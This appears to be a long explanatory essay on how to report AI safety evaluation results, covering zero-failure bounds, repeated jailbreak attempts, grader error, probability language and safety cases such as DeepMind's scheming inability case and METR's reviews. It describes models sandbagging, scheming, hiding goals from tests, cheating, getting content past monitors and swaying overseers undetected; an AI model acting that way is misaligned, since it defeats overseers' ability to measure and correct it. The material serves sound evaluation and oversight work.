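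Hours may also be the wrong unit. Kaur's rule counts a tester's whole campaign as one trial. Under that rule, if twelve testers all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another tester like them would succeed is 22%. A report should therefore give the number of testers as well as the total hours.

### Attackers who adapt and try again

The zero-failure bound applies only to requests that resemble a random draw from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. They study the refusals, change whatever seemed to trigger them and reuse anything that partly worked, and they have broken many published defences this way. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, ordinary users may never send that prompt, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

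Even an attacker who repeats the same prompt can succeed, because models choose their words partly at random. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), about 42% of 50 harmful goals produced at least one success in 100 attempts with no special attack prompt. That figure is approximate because it comes from the author's informal reading of the answers, but it is a good reason not to treat one refusal as proof that a model will always refuse.

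Testers who try each prompt only once can also misjudge which attack is most dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that success grows faster with more attempts for some attacks than for others, so an attack that looks weaker on the first attempt can become the more successful one after several. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and report success both per attempt and cumulatively. Choosing the number afterwards would let a developer stop at whichever point looked best.

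For a task with several steps, the risk depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times from each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. The paper then calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The clean record supports up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. When the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk in the first case but multiplies it by about 16 in the second. The limits of 169 and ten both assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test does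 not check.

### Averages and the worst category

Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover ten kinds of harm, with 100 prompts each. A model that fails on 3% of biological weapons prompts and never on anything else has an average failure rate of 0.3%, right at the overall bound. For a single category, 100 clean prompts support a bound of only 3%. If they come from five templates with a ρ of 0.5, they provide less evidence than ten independent prompts, and the rough bound is about 27%. Few readers of "no failures in 1,000 prompts" would guess that the biological weapons result was so weak. Bowyer and colleagues similarly advise analysing each part of a benchmark separately, because questions from different parts are not draws from one population.

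Risk can be just as uneven within a category. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer. Many queries that the model nearly always refused still had a small chance of producing one, and much of the risk came from the few queries with the highest chances. The researchers took the ten riskiest queries in a small test, fitted a line to how risk rose towards the extreme, and extended it to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

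This method provides more information than a count of zero harmful answers, because a query can have a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer even if the one answer sampled was harmless. But Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. A factor of ten is also a wide margin when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

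### The grader's mistakes

In large tests, another AI model usually grades which answers are harmful. If this grader catches only 90% of harmful answers, the developer has to divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it from 0.3% to 0.33%. If it catches half, the bound doubles. The catch rate is also uncertain. By the same zero-failure formula, a grader that correctly flagged all 20 harmful answers in a trial could still miss 14% of harmful answers in general. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) gives a method for handling this. People label a small set of answers, which the developer uses to estimate how often the grader misses harm and how often it raises false alarms. The method then adjusts the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates.

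The grader's false alarm rate helps check a perfect score. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would almost certainly flag at least one of 1,000 safe answers. If the published result is zero, either the grader hardly ever raises false alarms or people reviewed its flags and overruled them. The report should state which happened and, if people overruled flags, how many.

Graders also disagree with one another. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI graders marked 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreement over particular answers for another 16.7%. Adding prompts does not remove the uncertainty from choosing one grader, so ordinary error bars become more misleading as a test grows. Messing projected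 that using three graders and three prompt wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Even graders that agree can all miss the same harmful answer, so a developer still needs people to label some answers.

### What to print beside a clean result

A reader needs the number of trials, how the testers chose them, the upper bound, the grader's error rate and the effort spent. Kaur's full template has more than 20 entries for each category of harm. It belongs in an appendix, but the main figures fit in a paragraph that can sit directly under the headline result:

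"We found no harmful answers in 1,000 prompts, each tried once. Three specialists spent four weeks writing the 50 templates behind these prompts, five for each of ten kinds of harm. Variants of a template tend to get the same result, so we estimate that the failure rate for prompts like these is at most 3.4% (95% confidence), and at most about 30% for any single kind of harm. Both figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same template, measured on an older model, and allow for an AI grader that caught 90 of 100 harmful answers labelled by people. We did not test repeated attempts or attackers who adapt their prompts."

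A developer who reads that draft may well write more templates before publishing, because the 30% is hard to defend and another thousand variants of the existing 50 templates would barely lower it.

For a red-teaming result, the developer should report the number of testers and their hours instead of the number of prompts: "Forty paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If others search with the same skill and at a constant rate, they could still find one as often as every 333 hours (95% upper bound)." The developer should count only the hours after the last change to the safeguard. Repeating old attacks after a repair shows only whether the repair stopped those attacks, so a new bound requires new attempts.

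## Stating confidence so that readers understand it

A statistical bound accounts only for random variation in one test. Most conclusions about risk also depend on judgements, such as whether the test tasks resemble real attacks and whether the model was holding back. The author has to tell readers how confident they are in those judgements.

Authors can state their confidence as a probability or a range, such as "about 4%, and at most 12%". Readers can compare this with the risk they are willing to accept, though a number can make a guess look like a measurement. An author who can't tell 4% from 7% can instead use a verbal scale tied to numbers, such as "very unlikely (below 10%)". Authors can also grade the quality of the evidence separately, so that readers know how easily new evidence could change the estimate. An important claim usually needs both an estimate and a grade.

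### The two scales of the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and its many authors have to mean the same thing by "likely". In the guidance note for its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC told them to use two measures. Likelihood is the probability that something happens or is true:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
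| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is a judgement about whether the finding is valid. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two grades into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. These levels have no percentages. In the previous report, "very high confidence" meant at least a nine in ten chance of being correct, which made confidence easy to confuse with likelihood.

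Suppose two developers each conclude that their model is very unlikely to help a beginner make a nerve agent. One has three uplift studies by separate outside teams, and their results agree. The other has only results from one set of multiple-choice questions. Under the IPCC's scheme, both could write "very unlikely", but the first might add "high confidence" and the second "low confidence". A regulator would then know that one more study could easily overturn the second claim.

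AI developers need to adapt the scheme. The lowest step on its likelihood scale is 0–1%, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe is enormous. "Very unlikely" allows up to 10%. For catastrophic harms, developers should add lower steps, such as "below 1 in 10,000", or give the number itself. Agreement among colleagues who ran the tests together also means less than agreement among research groups around the world, so the author should say who agreed. Because "low" can describe both a risk and the confidence in it, "weak evidence" is clearer than "low confidence".

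### How people read probability words

FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a study in which the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what probability they thought various IPCC sentences conveyed. Of the people who saw only the IPCC's words, 27% interpreted them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw the numerical ranges.

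Most misreadings were too close to the middle of the probability scale. Fordham University, where Budescu worked, gives the example of a sentence that called more frequent heat waves "very likely". The IPCC meant a probability above 90%, but the vast majority of readers took it to mean about 70%. Adding numbers helped most with the most extreme words, doubling the rate of correct readings.

In an earlier American experiment, people misread the terms even when they could look them up in the IPCC's table, so a glossary at the back of a system card probably won't help readers much. The numerical range should appear beside the term every time it is used. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a term's range when the data allow it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

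None of these readers was assessing an AI model, and a company's risk officer may do better than the public. If readers of AI safety results also interpret these terms as closer to 50%, they will think a "very unlikely" harm is more probable than the author meant, which at least does not falsely reassure them, but they will take a warning that misuse is "very likely" too lightly. Most people in the international study misread the terms even when the numbers were printed, so an important figure also needs a plain explanation.

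### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some writers leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 people in total. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, some with the uncertainty stated as a numerical range or in words. They then rated how uncertain the figure was and how much they trusted it and its source.

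In one study, people noticed when statistics were presented as uncertain, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source. Saying that uncertainty existed, without giving its size, could lower trust in both, though this varied between countries. Two further studies, one on environmental and economic figures, also found that ranges did little damage to trust.

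These findings are a good reason to print a range, but they are weaker evidence of how people will respond when an AI company does so. The participants mostly read ordinary statistics, and a developer reporting on its own product has an obvious interest in the result.

### "Very low but not negligible"

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible" and stated its confidence in a separate sentence. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic called the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

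"Very low but not negligible" suggests that readers should take the risk seriously without worrying much, but it could describe a chance of one in 200 or one in 200,000. It is also easier to distort than a number. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* kept the full phrase, but Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) shortened it to "low, but not negligible". Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different ratings, so dropping "very" raised the reported risk by one grade.

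Outside reviewers have had to separate the risk rating from the evidence themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but found several weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. In particular, it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. In May METR went further and found that Anthropic's February report on risk across its models did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk that AI, by automating research, dangerously speeds up AI development. A survey of how people used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

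A change of rating can be just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, models acting in ways their developers would object to) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an argument whose claims supported "very low", and says Anthropic then raised the rating because of greater uncertainty. A reader who sees only the new label can't tell whether the models became more dangerous, which calls for stronger safeguards, or the evidence got worse, which calls for better tests.

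Anthropic described the risk from automated research better in the same report. It rated the risk low and said separately that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk had been low but still considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

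thezvi would let uncertainty raise the rating, and there is a case for doing so. Suppose a risk is 0.1% if an argument is right and 10% if it is wrong, and there is a 5% chance that it is wrong. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, six times the original figure. The overall figure is the right one for a decision, but the author should also print the 0.1% and the 5%, since a reviewer may accept one and dispute the other.

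Stating confidence in words also makes it hard to check whether a conclusion follows from its supporting claims. In the table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), four supporting claims use "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", while the conclusion uses "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion can be sound if the four lines of evidence are largely independent, because each then rules out some of what the others missed. The combined evidence is weaker if one hidden problem, such as a model that behaves well only when tested, could make several of them misleading at once. Without numbers, readers can't tell how much independence Anthropic assumed.

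### Two ways to misread "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its risk framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) kept the doubt in its headline. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), published a day later, left it out. The site's summary said "cannot rule out", but anyone who read only the headline would have thought OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level.

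Other readers take such statements as a formality. That same month, thezvi wrote of no longer taking companies' threshold documents literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. thezvi also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model that technically stays below the line. thezvi was discussing risk thresholds in general, and has reasons for the cynicism. But someone who reads "cannot rule out" this way will learn almost nothing from it, because they will judge the company only by what it does later.

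OpenAI changed its plans for Astra even though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, so neither reading fits. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused some work and slowed the model down. In September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full hacking power at the broad release.

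Readers can make both mistakes because the phrase describes a gap in the evidence but not the likelihood. A developer could truthfully use it for a 2% chance or a 60% chance. It may mean that the model did alarmingly well, or that the tests were too easy to settle the question. OpenAI was more informative about GPT-5 in 2025, when it said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but would apply the safeguards for that level of capability as a precaution. Readers could see the threshold, the state of the evidence and the action, although they still had no estimate of the odds.

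A developer could supply all four: "The model solved nine of our ten hardest exercises, so these tests can no longer show whether it has reached our critical threshold. We think there is about a one in four chance that it has. Until harder tests are ready, we will treat it as if it has."

### When hedging protects only the author

An official who asks whether a hospital can safely use a model and gets four pages of qualifications can reasonably call the answer useless. Vague hedges also protect the people who write them. A company that says it "cannot rule out" harm can point to that warning if something goes wrong, and nobody can show the warning was mistaken if nothing does.

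Both complaints are fair for hedges that would fit any result, but much less so for numerical estimates. If a developer gives a 10% chance to each of 50 events and 20 of them happen, outsiders can see that its estimates were too low. Catastrophes are too rare for such a record, but the developer can also forecast nearer events, such as whether outside testers will find a universal jailbreak within three months of launch. A poor record on these forecasts would be a reason to discount its estimates of rarer harms. Giving numbers exposes authors to more blame than they face now, which may be one reason so many prefer to describe their confidence in words.

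Leaving out the uncertainty is also risky. van der Bles, quoted by the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, warns that people may react badly if they end up feeling misled by estimates reported as absolutes. To keep the result usable, the author can lead with the recommendation and include only the doubts that might change it. The hospital official needs to hear "suitable for drafting letters, untested for dosages" before anything about confidence intervals.

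### What would change the conclusion, and by how much

A good caveat states the level of confidence in terms readers can understand. In February, Anthropic warned that jumps in capability, new reasoning mechanisms or broader autonomous use could invalidate its conclusions about Opus 4.6, according to Axios. Readers learn from this warning what to watch for, but not how large a change would matter or what the new rating would be.

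A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August shows why a risk rating should state its assumptions and how it would change if they were wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons misuse did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". A useful caveat in February would have read: "This rating assumes that our classifiers screen all outside traffic. If tens of thousands of people had unscreened access, we would rate the risk 'low'." Writing this caveat might also have led someone to check the assumption.

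Writers can use the same test to fix a vague statement. The invented model Alder 2 failed to take over any of 24 simulated company networks. Suppose its developer wrote: "We are fairly confident that Alder 2 poses little risk to company networks, although we cannot rule it out."

1. Name the event and give a number. "We estimate a 4% chance, and at most 12%, that an unskilled attacker using this version of Alder 2 could take over a small, undefended company network in ten attempts."
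2. Grade the evidence and give the reason. "The evidence is moderate. A model trained for hacking took over 15 of our 24 test networks with the same set-up, so the test can detect the ability. But the networks were simulated, and no outside team has repeated the work."
3. Say what would change the estimate, and by how much. "If an outside team with better tools got Alder 2 to take over three of the 24 networks, we would raise our estimate to about 15% and would not release the model without a classifier."

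The 12% is the zero-failure bound for 24 independent trials. The other two figures come from a Bayesian estimate that first treats every success rate as equally likely. It adds one to the number of takeovers and two to the number of networks, which gives 1/26 for the actual result and 4/26 for the imagined one. Both the bound and the estimate assume that the simulated networks are a fair sample of real ones, which is the main reason for calling the evidence moderate instead of strong.

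## Writing the result as a bounded safety argument

A conclusion about risk usually depends on several results and on the assumptions that connect them. A safety case sets these out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation, rail and nuclear companies have long written safety cases, and some AI developers now do too. Each caveat appears beside the step it weakens, so a reader who distrusts one test can see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

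### The parts, from top to bottom

An author starts with the conclusion and works down to the evidence.

1. The top claim is the one sentence that the author wants readers to accept. It names the system, the harm and how sure the author is.
2. The context is the version, users, tools and period that the claim covers. METR (2026), for instance, limited one review to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and added in a footnote that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.
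3. Sub-claims are smaller claims that together would establish the top claim. The author keeps splitting them until each is narrow enough to check.
4. The argument explains why the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true. Authors can easily forget to write it down, because it seems obvious to them.
5. Evidence, such as test results and logs, supports the lowest sub-claims. Each item needs a sentence on why it bears on the claim.
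6. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, as when an outsider gets the model to do what it supposedly can't. Others suggest only that the evidence doesn't support the claim, as when the model may have failed a test on purpose.
7. Residual doubts are the defeaters that the author could neither answer with evidence nor avoid by narrowing the claim. The author estimates how much risk they leave and explains why that risk is acceptable.

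### A small case for Alder 2

An inability case argues that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. The invented model Alder 2, which failed to take over any of 24 simulated company networks, could have one with this top claim:

"An unskilled attacker working alone with Alder 2 would probably fail to take over a small, undefended company network. We put the chance of success at 4%."

The context is the version the developer tested in August 2026, without refusals or fine-tuning, and with standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each network. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

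| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater | What the developer does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't supply the steps that Alder 2 gets wrong | Only the opinion of the developer's security staff | Alder 2 gained a foothold on nine networks, and the attacker might hire someone to finish the job | Adds "working alone" to the top claim, and plans a trial in which novices start from the nine footholds |
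| The test networks are no harder to take over than real ones | Engineers copied common small-business set-ups | Real companies make mistakes that the engineers didn't think of | Lists this as a residual doubt |
| The test would have revealed the ability | A model trained for hacking took over 15 of the 24 networks | Alder 2 may have held back | Reports that its foothold rate was the same whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test, and lists unvoiced suspicion as a residual doubt |
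| Alder 2 took over none of the test networks | Logs of all 240 runs | The scoring program may have missed a takeover | Has someone read the logs of every run with a foothold |

The argument is that a model able to take over real networks would have taken over some of the test networks, and the test would have shown it. Since Alder 2 took over none, and a lone novice can't supply the skills it lacks, the attacker would probably fail.

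Caveats about scope, such as "working alone", belong in the top claim or the context, because a reader who misses them will believe something the developer never tested. Caveats about inference belong beside the sub-claim they could weaken, and only the unanswered ones go into the list of residual doubts. Writing out the first sub-claim also reveals a gap that can't be seen in the test log. The developer is making a claim about people who use the model but has tested only the model.

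### DeepMind's case on scheming

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. The top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind first argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness roughly means that a model knows what it is and how people use and monitor it, and can act on that knowledge. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Second, it argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five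 tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports a review by six people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that treats a case as complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

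To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope, modelled the system, and worked out its own routes to severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the case, searched every step for defeaters, and criticised the other's list. Finally, the team weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Many of the problems had already come up in the first reading.

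Some of the problems were in the top claim. In the abstract, DeepMind called its model "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, but in the diagram of the argument it wrote that the model "could not" cause severe harm, and did not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader claim deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would stop severe harm whatever its cause. But the evidence was about scheming, and someone who saw only the diagram might think the evidence covered misuse too. DeepMind also set no threshold for "severe harm" and did not say whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

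The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that AI agents may act too fast for human overseers, and that its human baselines were few and noisy. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the risk these defeaters left nor explained why it was acceptable.

The most damaging new defeater was that a deployment can make up for an ability the model lacks. The model needs less situational awareness to misuse a password that someone left in its instructions, and less stealth if software chains together many harmless-looking actions. The reviewers concluded that a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm, so DeepMind should have to show that Gemini lacked both.

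The reviewers also offered two historical counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is a good example because the losses were around $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show how much damage one approved change can do, but not how easily a scheming model could get such a change approved.

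### The counter-case on evaluations

In their first counter-case, the reviewers argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that Gemini lacked the two abilities. They raised six objections and considered any one of them, if strong, enough to make that case.

- A model with situational awareness would have both the means and a motive to hide it by sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this but took no measures against it.
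- Nine of the eleven awareness tests turned on whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file. By the reviewers' count, there were really about three distinct tests.
- Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor.
- The tests recorded what the model did. A model that understood its situation and chose not to act on it would have got the same score.
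- For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can do just by observing behaviour. By the zero-failure formula, it would take about three billion clean trials.
- DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests were a sufficient kind of evidence for such a claim.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

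Some of the objections are easier for DeepMind to answer than others. No safety case built mainly on tests of an AI model could meet the one-in-a-billion standard, so that is an objection to the method. The reviewers also criticise DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, but no developer can currently prove that. It would be fairer to ask how often DeepMind's checks catch a model that has been told to sandbag. The objection about configuration files is more useful because DeepMind could answer it by writing different tests.

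Two further counter-cases concerned problems outside the tests themselves. The first was that DeepMind relies on human overseers, who get tired, trust the machine too much and can be manipulated. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. The second was that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company, such as how it controls updates and whether anyone can veto a release under commercial pressure.

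The reviewers recommended that DeepMind narrow the top claim to scheming in a specified deployment, or argue against the other routes to harm. They wanted tests of the whole system, including its tools and memory, and evidence that human overseers catch sabotage. They also asked developers to identify the weakest parts of their cases and the changes that would invalidate those cases. A case should list the company as its author instead of individual employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release and criticism is easier when it isn't aimed at a person.

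The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for deployment. If it was research, some of the gaps, such as the missing hazard log, matter much less. The reviewers praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit and for publishing the tests. They found that the case did not justify its conclusion, which leaves open whether Gemini was dangerous.

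### METR's report on GPT-5

An evaluator can also narrow a conclusion by naming the threats it covers and the statements the evaluator took on trust. METR did both in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR later summarised the report as concluding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or through rogue replication, in which a model obtains and keeps the resources to run independently of people.

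Test scores alone could not support this conclusion, since OpenAI might have trained the model in a way that made the scores misleading. METR therefore asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident in the results.

METR used the same approach in November 2025 for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and published a table that matched each of its assumptions with a statement from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR noted that it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

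METR also put a date and a number on its conclusion. Its upper estimate was that by April 2026 OpenAI's models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. METR considered models below 20 hours not capable enough to pose either threat, but it could not rule out a breakthrough that would make progress faster than the trend.

If someone later reveals that OpenAI withheld a powerful technique, readers of that table will know which assumption failed. But much of the argument still depends on OpenAI's word, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. The same approval requirement applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, again using OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

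### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR made its own argument in these evaluations, but it has also reviewed developers' arguments, including Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described eight routes by which the model might contribute to a catastrophe and made four general claims against all of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) separately rates each claim's reasoning and METR's agreement with the claim.

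| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Agrees |
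| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR had two major disagreements. It worried that the model might recognise the alignment tests, and it had seen misbehaviour that those tests missed. In its own tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

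METR also thought that Anthropic had very little evidence of a limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey in which none of 16 people believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. These five changed their answers only after a follow-up, which might have pressured them.

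METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, in part because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. In May, it reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, which covered automated research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence persuaded it. A developer that quotes "METR agrees" in such a case takes credit for evidence that its own argument did not include.

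In its February review, METR also noted that Anthropic's new report had left out a condition. Anthropic's conclusion in its 2025 pilot report had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. METR wanted this condition restored because one of the eight routes was sabotage of research at other AI companies. Anthropic revised the new report in March, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published both versions of the review and recommended the first, so readers can see what Anthropic fixed only after outside review.

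The terms of these reviews affect how much weight they deserve. Anthropic had the right to veto both the February review and the October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic did not redact anything in that case.

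In November METR saw much more, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

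### Confidence in the whole argument

If an argument has five independent steps that must all hold, and the author is 95% sure of each, the chance that they all hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, the author would need to be about 99% sure of each step.

This calculation also shows where more work would help. Suppose Alder 2's developer is 95% sure of each of three sub-claims, but only 70% sure that the test networks are no harder than real ones. Its confidence in the whole argument is then about 60%. Making one of the stronger sub-claims certain would raise that only to 63%, but raising the weak one to 95% would bring it to 81%.

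The 60% is the chance that the argument is sound, not the chance that an attacker will fail, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is unsound. If the chance of a takeover is 4% when the argument is sound and 30% when it isn't, the overall chance is about 14%. This is higher than the 12% upper bound that the developer calculated from the test, because that bound allowed only for luck in the test results.

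Multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong answer when the steps are not independent. If the five steps tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold could be as high as 95%. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 75%, so the 77% from multiplying is already close to the worst case.

Dependence between claims weakens an argument more when only one of them has to be true. DeepMind's argument required Gemini to lack only one of two abilities. With a 10% chance of being wrong about each, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1% if the errors were independent. But a model that was sandbagging might have fooled both sets of tests, in which case the chance could be as high as 10%.

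The solution is to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have already happened. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates expected loss from an AI system this way, multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that this failure gets past the controls and causes harm, and then by the average severity of that harm. A monitor that catches 99% of ordinary failures may catch a much smaller share of those caused by a model that is trying to avoid it, so the second probability has to be measured on the same kind of failure as the first.

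Such a calculation leaves out any step that nobody thought of, and its inputs are often guesses. Barrett and colleagues decided not to publish numerical estimates of how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. When the inputs are that rough, the product is more useful for comparing steps than as a figure to report.

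### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is, and a developer also has a commercial reason to do so. Critics add that staff can end up producing a safety case just because a rule requires one. Both happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that writing its safety case had become a box-ticking exercise.

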